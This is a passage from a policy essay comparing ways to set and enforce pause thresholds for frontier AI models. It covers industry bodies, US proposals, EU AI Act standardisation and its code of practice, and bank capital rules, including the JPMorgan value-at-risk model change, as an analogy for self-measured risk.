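In the first phase of Hassabis's plan, companies would volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Kahn describes this as *at least* 30 days. The difference matters because a company could satisfy the first version by handing over a model the day before release. Thirty days is also short for the harder tests. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that testing a single skill that novices lack takes a couple of weeks, and simulations of a full attack take longer to prepare.

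In the second phase, a model would have to pass a release review before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This threshold would apply only to deployment, so the developer could continue to train the model and use it internally without passing. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its own agents, before any release review would have begun. A model that speeds up AI research could likewise do most of that work inside the company that built it.

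Hassabis writes that the system could be "ratcheted up" to include coordinating a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". This is the closest the proposal comes to a pause threshold, but it leaves out the main parts of one: who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what evidence they would need and how the slowdown would end.

Stan notes that the enforcement powers of the companies' planned authority have not been set out. FINRA can expel a firm, which is a serious threat because federal law requires most brokers to belong. A developer that disliked one of the new authority's rulings, by contrast, could presumably leave and keep selling its models. An agreement among competitors to stop work might also raise competition-law problems that a federal supervisor could help resolve.

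### Why rivals might write a better standard, or a worse one

Even an unsupervised body would change who can edit a threshold. Anthropic's board can amend Anthropic's policy alone, but it would have to persuade Google and OpenAI before changing a shared scoring rule. Rivals could also scrutinize each other's proposals. If OpenAI proposed a test that made its own models look unusually safe, Anthropic's engineers would be able to see why and would have a commercial reason to object.

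This works best for rules that affect one company more than another. All three would lose money from a threshold that halted everyone at about the same time, so none would have much reason to complain that it was too lenient. The leading company might even want a slightly higher threshold than the others would, since it would reach it first.

Critics question whether the founders should have this role. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in September that nobody disputes the need for guardrails and that the dispute is "over who writes them". He accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel under the guise of safety. His company competes with theirs, but his point about participation does not depend on that rivalry. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although the standards could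 apply to them later if their models became capable enough. They would then have to follow rules written by three competitors.

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products. His approach would avoid giving three rivals control over everyone's standards, but each company would set its own safety tests and judge its own results.

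Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now directs the safety organisation LawZero, had a more practical complaint about Hassabis's version. He told reporters that he understood the case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted independent audits and a clear plan for making the rules mandatory. The plan has since moved away from what he wanted. According to 李, a person who had taken part in work related to the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding one.

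Kahn concludes that a FINRA for AI might not be the best model but could be the closest thing available under the current administration. He wrote that in July, when federal supervision still seemed likely. His argument is weaker for an authority without that supervision, but it still has some force if each company would otherwise keep using its own definitions. It would be stronger if the founders published drafts and responded to outside comments, which they could do without an act of Congress.

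### Auditors without a standard

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which refers to the accord as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", lists four promises. Each company will set up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to carry out those controls, hire an external auditor to evaluate the controls and the team, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

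The accord sets no technical standard and names no auditor. A company with vague controls could therefore pass its audit by following them. Companies also pick their auditors, who would know that they might lose the next contract if they wrote a harsh report. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, counts this freedom as a strength because it avoids government licensing and lets the rules adapt. It also points out that auditing a company's procedures can reveal flaws before any harm occurs.

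Cato argues that the accord is partly enforceable because the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public promise. This is plausible, but only for promises specific enough that a breach can be proved. An official could probably prove that a company had skipped an audit, but would find it much harder to prove that its controls were not "robust". The threat of enforcement therefore gives a cautious lawyer another reason to keep the wording vague.

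Bills in Congress take a similar approach, including the FRONTIER Act, which relies on independent verifiers. The planned authority might supply the standard that those verifiers apply, and it is also intended to certify auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would then help write both the standard and the qualifications for the people who check whether the companies meet it.

### Government as the author

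According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has instead called for a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day, much like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This would provide the missing enforcement powers, but an agency that can block a product may still depend on the manufacturer's measurements. The FAA has long let employees of aircraft makers approve parts of their own company's designs on its behalf. Investigators criticised the arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

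In September Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-part plan for slowing AI development. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for others, promising to give outside evaluators permanent employee-level access to the company. This could improve tests more than many formal rules would, because the evaluators could see which prompts and tools the company uses when it wants the best performance. Access alone wouldn't give them a say in which results are too dangerous or what Anthropic must do about them.

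Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control. Events in June gave his argument some support. Axios reported that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. The government had shown that it could impose a halt, but it had no written threshold for starting one or condition for ending it. Companies could reasonably fear that an agency would use vague standards for political purposes.

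The government already has a body that could write technical standards, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. CAISI already evaluates frontier models, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only after negotiations and testing with the department. ETV Bharat reports that some industry insiders doubt whether CAISI has the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models. Those insiders may prefer a body of their own, so their opinion deserves some caution, but CAISI's recent leadership changes are also a reason for doubt. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job, Collin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic.

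Removing Burns avoided one possible conflict of interest, but the centre lost someone who knew how a frontier laboratory tests its models. With less expertise, the centre would have to rely more on what developers tell it. It could rely on them less by hiring people with this experience under strict rules about shareholdings and future jobs, and by paying for enough computing power to repeat the companies' tests.

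Britain's AI Security Institute is another public body that could write the standards. It was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Florida in December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the AI companies to work with the institute on them, so developers would contribute to this text as well. But the institute would control the draft and could publish it over their objections.

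## The European Union's standards committee and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already provides two ways to turn its requirements into technical rules. Companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for hiring, education or critical infrastructure, can follow harmonised standards from a committee called JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, jointly set up the committee in June 2021. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, can follow a code of practice.

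None of JTC 21's current standards contains a pause threshold. They cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping, data quality and cybersecurity, and a company could meet all of them without having to stop training a model. The committee is relevant here because it shows who takes part when a government asks a standards body to write rules for AI. If the EU ever wanted a standard test for a dangerous capability, it might well ask the same organisations.

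### How a private text gains legal force

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and properly supervised, but it leaves the technical details to standards. In February 2026 the European Commission explained the procedure to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, the committee writes it, and the Commission assesses it. If the Commission approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a system that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance another way, but that is slower and riskier, so most will probably use the standard.

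The Commission can reject a standard but does not rewrite it. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They advise on the law, and the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content that complies with the law. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after publication.

Under the Commission's checklist for approving standards, a standard's text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A pause threshold that relied on "holistic judgement", as OpenAI's does, would probably fail, and so would a test that let the analyst decide after the runs how to count cheating. But a precise test with a lenient pass mark would meet these criteria, because a limit of 270 hours on METR's time horizon is as reproducible as a limit of 11 hours.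 To judge whether a limit was too lenient, the Commission would need a level in the law to compare it with, and the AI Act requires only that the remaining risk of a high-risk system be "acceptable".

### Counting the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to find out who writes these standards. Its report *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, identified 143 people who claimed to be involved in JTC 21.

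| Affiliation | People | Share of those identified |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

The researchers built this list themselves because CEN-CENELEC does not publish one. They searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others who were named in colleagues' posts or described the work in their conference profiles. They could not confirm every claim and acknowledged that some members don't advertise their role.

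The European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. It accepted that most of them came from industry and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that civil society clearly had more experts on this committee than on committees for other product-safety rules.

If the committee had exactly 200 members, the researchers missed 57 of them. The share from companies and consultancies would then be 39% (78 people) if none of the missing members worked for such firms, and 68% (135 people) if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership, but one possible reason is that consultants can attract clients by mentioning their committee work on LinkedIn.

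CEN-CENELEC seems never to have responded to the count directly, and the committee's secretariat did not reply when the researchers asked for a list of members. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC said JTC 21 had "the widest participation of stakeholders ever engaged in European AI standardization". That is easy to achieve in such a young field, and it doesn't show what share of the members work for AI companies.

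According to the Commission, however, the committee's own survey, which began in March 2025, showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't see how many people answered or how the survey classified consultants. The classification of consultants could explain much of the disagreement. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's list counted as independents, the corporate share would fall from 55% to 38%, and the two counts could be roughly consistent.

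### What a head count misses

Neither figure shows who influenced the text. A company with one excellent drafter may achieve more than a company with four people who rarely speak. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting, who described several ways companies can influence the text. The interviewees were not a random sample, and many of those quoted were already worried about corporate power, so the interviews are better evidence of how influence could work than of how often it occurs.

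National standards bodies vote on drafts. A multinational can join the national committee in every country where it has a branch and support the same position in each. One anonymous expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers have a right to take part but can't vote.

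Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) adds that Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. Corporate interests made up 56% of the French national committee, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, which limits this influence. But another expert pointed out that a delegate can abstain in a way that encourages everyone else to object.

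An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that a draft often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and set the starting point for everyone else. Developers would have the same advantage if a committee started work on pause thresholds, because they already have safety frameworks to submit.

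Civil society members can sometimes offset this by being very active, and they told the researchers that they had made a difference. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the risk-management and quality-management standards. A lack of money still limits what such groups can do. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its standards work on all subjects, including AI.

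### A definition of risk that would have changed the standard

One dispute shows how an industry text can enter the process and how an outside check can remove it. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, and a Microsoft employee had edited it. According to an expert who sat on both the international and European committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it to meet this requirement.

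In the AI Act, "risk" means possible harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, while in the international standard it means risk to the organisation. The same expert said that the second definition would have allowed companies to balance people's rights against profit. For example, if a hiring tool unfairly rejected some applicants but correcting it would cost more than the expected complaints, a company managing risks to itself might leave the tool alone. A company managing risks to applicants would have to address the problem.

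The Commission ruled that the international standard was unsuitable for this part of the law. The committee went through it line by line, kept what fitted, and replaced the rest with its own text. The argument delayed the start of work on the European standard by more than a year. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs for the committee, reported that the working group agreed unanimously on its draft in October 2025.

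In this case a large company did not get its preferred text, which is evidence that such companies do not simply control the committee. The text failed because the law contained its own definition of risk and the Commission compared the two definitions. The expert said that nobody on the international committee had challenged the text's definition until the question arose in Europe. The law has no comparable definition against which to check a pause threshold.

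More such cases may follow. ETUC listed 11 documents on AI that CEN-CENELEC had published by mid-2025, most of them adopted from international standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. Of the editors it could identify for the international texts, six out of seven represented companies.

### Why outsiders cannot trace the wording

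To show capture in the narrower sense that Wei and colleagues use, a researcher would have to link a company's action to a worse rule. CEN-CENELEC's confidentiality rules make this very difficult. Participants may not reveal who else took part, and working documents stay inside the organisations involved. The public can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they see only the proposed text, not who asked for which sentence.

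Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked that the committee follow the rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission answered that those rules require members to have no conflict of interest, so they would exclude every AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good argument against banning companies but a much weaker one for keeping their names secret, since publishing a list of members and their employers would exclude nobody.

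The Commission also says that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The EU's Court of Justice has required public access to finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but it has not decided whether the public may see minutes and membership lists. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that important issues about transparency remained, and asked for her team to meet Commission officials by mid-June.

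### Handing the late drafts to a smaller group

The committee was supposed to deliver its standards by August 2025, but in April it said the work would continue into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). Agreement was slow partly because so many people had views on the standards. ETUC reported in September 2025 that the draft on risk management alone had received more than 1,300 comments.

In mid-October, the boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments". If the result of the public enquiry was positive, the national bodies would skip their usual final vote. The committee would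 address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

Several project leaders asked CEN-CENELEC in a letter to restore the normal process. They argued that handing drafts to chosen experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The law firm CMS noted in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that the measures affected drafts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that critics expected serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC replied in its update that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone and that the measures were temporary. The committee's chair also prepared a plan to carry out the decision while taking the experts' concerns into account.

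Skipping the vote means that if someone discovers during the enquiry that a test is easy to cheat, the committee could publish the flawed version first and correct it later. The Commission has promised to assess every draft before the enquiry begins, which should catch some problems, but it won't have read the public's comments by then. The Commission can still refuse to give the finished standard legal effect.

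Choosing "already active" experts also favours organisations that can afford to keep people active. CEN-CENELEC had good reason to want them, since newcomers would have needed months to learn the drafts. A committee writing a pause threshold would have even more reason to use a small group, since slow drafting can leave a test out of date. But whoever chose the members would largely determine the test's design.

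Commission officials supported the faster process and, according to the ETUC's December 2025 newsletter, blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies had deliberately slowed the work because they preferred international standards. The interviewees offered no direct evidence, and a shortage of experts would cause much the same delay.

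Whatever its cause, the delay led the Commission to propose in November 2025 that the rules for high-risk systems apply only once the necessary standards and other support were available. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the version that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Fixed dates are safer than a link to the committee's progress. If a law required companies to pause only after a committee had agreed on a test, every company on the committee would have a reason to delay agreement.

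### Should the Commission write the contested standards?

Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, are among those who think standards bodies should not write some of these rules. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their report. They found that the AI standards process lacked adequate public scrutiny, accountability and opportunities to participate, which allowed well-resourced companies to shape the standards in their own interest.

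The proposed remedy is to divide standards between two tracks. Standards bodies would continue to write rules that make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety protection. The Commission would oversee "common specifications", written through a more open process, where the provider's interests directly conflict with other people's or where the rules cause serious political disagreement. A pause threshold concerns safety, but it would seem to belong with the Commission because the developer would lose money from a halt, while other people would bear the risk if work continued.

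The AI Act already allows the Commission to issue common specifications for high-risk systems. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also said it had enough expertise to assess the standards itself, and about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But writing a standard takes more work than reviewing one, and the Commission would still need engineers who knew how the companies tested their products.

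### How the code of practice handles acceptable risk

The second route is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies to the models that pause thresholds mainly concern. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Following it is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act.

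Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups that drafted the code. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that developers could also discuss the content with the chairs in dedicated workshops that other participants did not attend. This shows that developers had better access, but not which sentences they changed. The organisation's statement that developers would do "the bulk of the work" was a prediction made six months before the final text.

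The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk.

1. The provider writes a safety framework, much as the leading developers already did, and gives it to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. It defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the level that its model has already reached. It also sets criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including a safety margin.
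3. It evaluates the model and estimates the risk that remains after safeguards.
4. It compares the result with its own criteria. If the risk is not acceptable, it must reduce the risk before it proceeds, which can mean holding back or withdrawing the model.
5. It reports its assessment and its reasons to the AI Office.

The code's rule about proceeding is a pause threshold, and each company sets its own number. Suppose two providers have equally capable models that complete 70% of a set of cyberattack tasks. One provider defines 60% as unacceptable without stronger safeguards, and the other chooses 80%. The first must stop and the second may continue, although both are following the code. Each would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, which is more than most company policies require.

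The second draft asked developers to state when they would not proceed. The final text makes the duty to stop clearer by committing them to proceed only if they have judged the risk acceptable. But companies still judge this by their own criteria rather than a common level, so the change strengthened the consequence of crossing a threshold but did not alter where the threshold is set.

The final text also requires evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. A provider does not need them if its model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Both exceptions are understandable, since outside evaluators are scarce and many updates are small. But the first could allow the same gradual drift as the Frontier Model Forum's relative assessments if a provider used it for a long series of slightly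 stronger models.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does. ETUC notes that signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty.

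### What the Commission can do about a lenient criterion

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Paskov and colleagues set out its main powers. It can demand information from a provider and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can then ask the provider to add safeguards or take the model off the market, and it can impose fines.

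These powers let the Commission provide the outside check that most pause thresholds lack. If a provider had chosen the 80% limit in the example above, officials could ask why, repeat the test with stronger elicitation, and demand more safeguards if the result seriously worried them.

They would still have to make the case for a different one. A company that exceeded a limit in a common standard would plainly have broken a rule, but a company that stayed within its own limit could answer that it had followed a code the Commission had approved. The Commission would then need to show that the criterion was poorly justified or that the model posed a serious risk, and the company would hold much of the evidence. The Commission's strongest remedy also concerns the sale of a model, and the AI Act does not expressly let it order a company to stop training.

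A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could supply the missing level. As of February 2026, the Commission's standards request to CEN-CENELEC covered only high-risk systems. An EU advisory forum had recommended general-purpose AI as one of the standardisation priorities for 2026, so a request may follow. JTC 21 could not have started on such a standard by itself, because in September 2025 its parent organisations postponed all new projects outside the existing request until the committee had dealt with the comments on the standards already requested.

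### An evaluation standards taskforce

The taskforce that Paskov and colleagues proposed in 2024 would instead put people from universities, civil society, auditing organisations and government in charge of the measurements. They would describe which experiments would demonstrate each systemic risk and publish standards for running them. They would also approve outside evaluators and audit the tests run by companies and the AI Office.

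Paskov and colleagues suggest two AI Act bodies that could host the taskforce, and the choice would determine how closely developers could be involved. Members of the Scientific Panel must be independent of AI providers, so company engineers could advise a taskforce there but not join it. The Advisory Forum allows industry members and includes CEN and CENELEC, which would make it easier to turn the taskforce's work into formal standards. The panel looks safer for pause thresholds because developers could still explain how to test their models without voting on the rules.

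The proposal would also make weak elicitation easier to spot. Developers would provide versions of their models without safeguards and allow the taskforce to fine-tune them. They would record how they tried to draw out each capability and how many hours their employees spent on it. If a company had spent two days on a biology test and two months on a coding benchmark, an auditor would know to check the biology test first.

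Even this body would have trouble updating standards quickly enough. Paskov and colleagues suggest updating them about every twelve months, or sooner after an official alert. A capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, so the alerts would have to trigger earlier updates reliably. Paskov and colleagues also worry that the taskforce could struggle to match industry salaries, that extra procedures might discourage new evaluators, and that standards could create a false sense of security.

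The taskforce's standards could establish that two companies measured the same skill in the same way, but under the code each company would still decide how much of that skill was acceptable. Paskov and colleagues wrote before the code was final and did not propose a common limit. The Commission could ask the taskforce to recommend one, though choosing a limit is not a purely technical decision.

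## Bank capital rules that let banks measure their own risk

Under the European code of practice, each AI company chooses its own limit on risk. Banking regulators instead set one limit for every bank and let the largest banks measure how close they are to it. Banks have worked this way since 2007, so researchers can compare the banks' estimates with the number of borrowers who defaulted, which nobody can yet do for estimates of catastrophic AI risk.

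The limit concerns capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. Losses use up this money first, so a bank with more capital can absorb more bad loans before its depositors are at risk. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international minimum, which countries then put into their own law. Its first agreement, Basel I (1988), required

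capital = 8% × the sum of (loan × risk weight).

The committee fixed the risk weights by broad category. A company loan had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent, whether the borrower was thriving or close to bankruptcy. Critics soon objected that this rewarded risk, because a riskier loan in the same category earned more interest but needed no more capital (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*).

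Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks keep fixed weights or, with a supervisor's approval, use their own models. A bank with an approved model estimates each borrower's probability of default within a year and puts it into the regulators' formula. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default, how much the borrower would owe by then, and how long the loan will run.

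For safe borrowers, the capital requirement rises steeply with the probability of default. In the basic version of the formula, a bank must hold €5.19 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending if the borrower's default probability is 0.38%, and €6.09 if it is 0.54%. The same increase would add far less for a much riskier borrower, so a bank saves the most capital by underestimating the risk of its safest borrowers.

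### Why regulators accepted the banks' models

Regulators wanted capital to follow risk more closely and wanted banks to build better systems for judging borrowers. To offset the cost of those systems, they set the formula so that banks with models would need slightly less capital on average. For the German loans that Behn and colleagues studied, the average risk weight was 61.6% under the fixed weights and would have been 59.0% under the formula.

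In 1993 the committee proposed a standard method for measuring the risk of trading losses. Large banks replied that their own models were more accurate, and in 1994 JPMorgan published its method, RiskMetrics, for anyone to use. The committee's 1996 rules instead let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they had to hold against trading losses. Trade associations, including the Institute of International Finance, then pressed for similar rules for loans.

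Political scientists disagree about whether this was capture. Ranjit Lall argued in 2012 that large banks got the rules they wanted partly because they reached the committee before other groups did. Kevin Young, studying the same lobbying, found that banks had extensive access but often failed to get what they wanted. The final text offers some support to both. Banks won the right to supply the inputs, but the committee kept control of the formula. It also refused to let capital requirements depend on how a bank's loans offset one another's risk, because it thought this too complex for most banks and supervisors.

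### One borrower, two reasons to estimate

Wei and colleagues' definition of capture also requires an outcome against the public interest. The German data provide some of the best evidence on this. Behn and colleagues examined corporate loans of at least €1.5 million between 2008 and 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted internal models. Supervisors had to approve the models one portfolio at a time and couldn't examine them all at once, so for several years the same bank held some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not. The bank reported default probabilities for both.

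Suppose two of these banks lent to the same manufacturer and both estimated the chance that it would default within a year. One had approval for the portfolio that contained its loan and the other was still waiting, so a lower estimate would reduce required capital only for the first. Behn and colleagues found that, for the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they were used to set required capital. For a typical borrower, correcting this gap would raise required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

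Banks also underestimated defaults on loans under the model rules. They reported an average default probability of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of these loans defaulted each year. For loans still awaiting approval, the estimates matched actual defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high in later years. The table divides the loans under the model rules into four equal groups.

| Reported default probability | Actual default rate as a multiple of reported | Capital per €100, using reported figures | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
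|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. The loans with the lowest reported risk accounted for €24.4 billion of this. Honest errors would explain part of the pattern, because sorting loans by reported risk puts accidental underestimates in the lowest group. But it also puts accidental overestimates in the highest group, and the banks reported too little risk even there.

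The design rules out several innocent explanations. A recession or a badly run borrower would affect both banks' estimates, and Behn and colleagues controlled for differences between banks in each year. Banks tended to seek approval for their best models first, and these were better at telling defaulters from other borrowers, so the approved estimates should have been more accurate. Among loans already under the model rules, banks with less capital also reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalised banks for the same borrower.

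These findings do not show that anyone lied. Banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on the loans under the model rules and 7.9% on the others, which suggests that lenders knew which were riskier, though Behn and colleagues inferred the rates from company accounts for a small part of the sample. They also found that the extra error came from loans made after the reform. Estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when the model rules began to apply. One possible reason for the error is that staff recorded fewer unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a firm's managers, which can lead even an approved model to estimate too little risk.

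Supervisors had checked these models. Before approval, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and afterwards it had to validate the model every year. But banks submitted their estimates for approval when accuracy helped them, and the estimates became less accurate once low figures saved them money. The same could happen with a dangerous-capability evaluation. Validating a test before its result can stop a release doesn't show how carefully a developer's staff will run the test once it can.

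Underreporting was worse under the advanced version of the rules, which left more of the risk measurement to the bank. It was milder for firms with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. Only 0.1% of the firms had such a rating, so this is weak evidence that banks take more care when someone can check their estimates.

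### Several banks' estimates of the same loan

Syndicated loans, which several banks share, provide similar evidence because each bank reports its own estimate of the same borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The link remained after they controlled for permanent differences between banks, so a generally optimistic bank could not explain it. It was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard to assess. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained loan prices less well, which suggests that they contained less information about risk.

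Banks can also disagree honestly about a borrower's risk. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links differences in risk estimates within loan syndicates to the banks' credit models and private information as well as to their incentives. A supervisor who sees two estimates for one borrower therefore can't tell which, if either, is biased. Bias becomes visible only across many loans, when the banks that most need lower estimates keep reporting them.

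### How a new model ended a breach at JPMorgan

Banks also use models to enforce their own trading limits, which work much like pause thresholds. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Some of its London traders dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank limited the office's value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on 95 trading days out of 100. An office that went over its limit had to reduce its risk or get permission to exceed it.

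In March 2013, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on what followed. In mid-January 2012, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and chief risk officer John Hogan approved a temporary limit of $140 million until the end of the month. Meanwhile, the office pressed for approval of a new model that one of its own analysts had built.

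For 27 January, the old model put the office's value-at-risk at $132 million, above the office's own limit of $95 million, and the new model put it at $66 million. JPMorgan's internal Model Review Group formally approved the new model on 30 January. This ended the breach, even though the traders had not sold the positions that caused it.

Traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office then added to their positions. The face value of the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. In May, the bank went back to its old risk model and corrected the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion.

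The office had started work on the new model in 2011, before the breach, and believed the old one overstated the risk. But JPMorgan's own inquiry found that staff had copied data by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look calmer than it was. The bank had told its federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, about the breach and the new model, and the subcommittee criticised the supervisor for not challenging either.

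In the delay formula, halving a measurement postpones a halt by one doubling time. JPMorgan changed its risk model while it was breaching a limit, which made an honest review harder because everyone involved knew which answer would end the breach. AI developers face the same problem when they revise a threshold that their next model may cross. JPMorgan could have run both models for several months and applied its limit to the higher figure until someone outside the trading office had explained the difference.

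### Approval, comparison and a floor

Regulators kept internal models after the financial crisis but gave banks less freedom in using them. European banks need a supervisor's permission for material changes to an approved model. The European Central Bank's guide to internal models (ECB, 2025) has chapters on model changes, validation and internal audit. For years, outsiders could see little of what these checks found. Most findings stayed in confidential supervisory channels, according to Thiele's *PD Model Backtesting in the Spotlight*. In April 2026, staff at the European Banking Authority published a systematic comparison of predicted and actual defaults.

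In 2013 the Basel Committee also published a comparison of 32 large banks, which it had asked to assess the same borrowers. Differences in the banks' methods could move a reported capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. Most of the variation in risk weights reflected differences in what the banks owned, but a substantial part did not. AI regulators could run a similar exercise by asking several developers to test the same openly available model. This would expose weak methods, though it might miss the bias that appears when a company tests its own product.

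Neither approval nor comparison removes the reward for a low estimate. The output floor, which the committee agreed in December 2017, removes it beyond a certain point. A bank adds up its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the standard formulas, and must use

the larger of (model total) and (72.5% × standard total).

Suppose the models give €50 billion and the standard formulas give €100 billion. The bank must use €72.5 billion, so its required capital at 8% rises from €4 billion to €5.8 billion. Making its models more optimistic would not lower that requirement. But a bank whose models give €90 billion could still reduce its required capital by lowering its estimates to the floor. Because the floor applies to the total, it can also miss optimistic estimates for one group of loans when the estimates for another are cautious.

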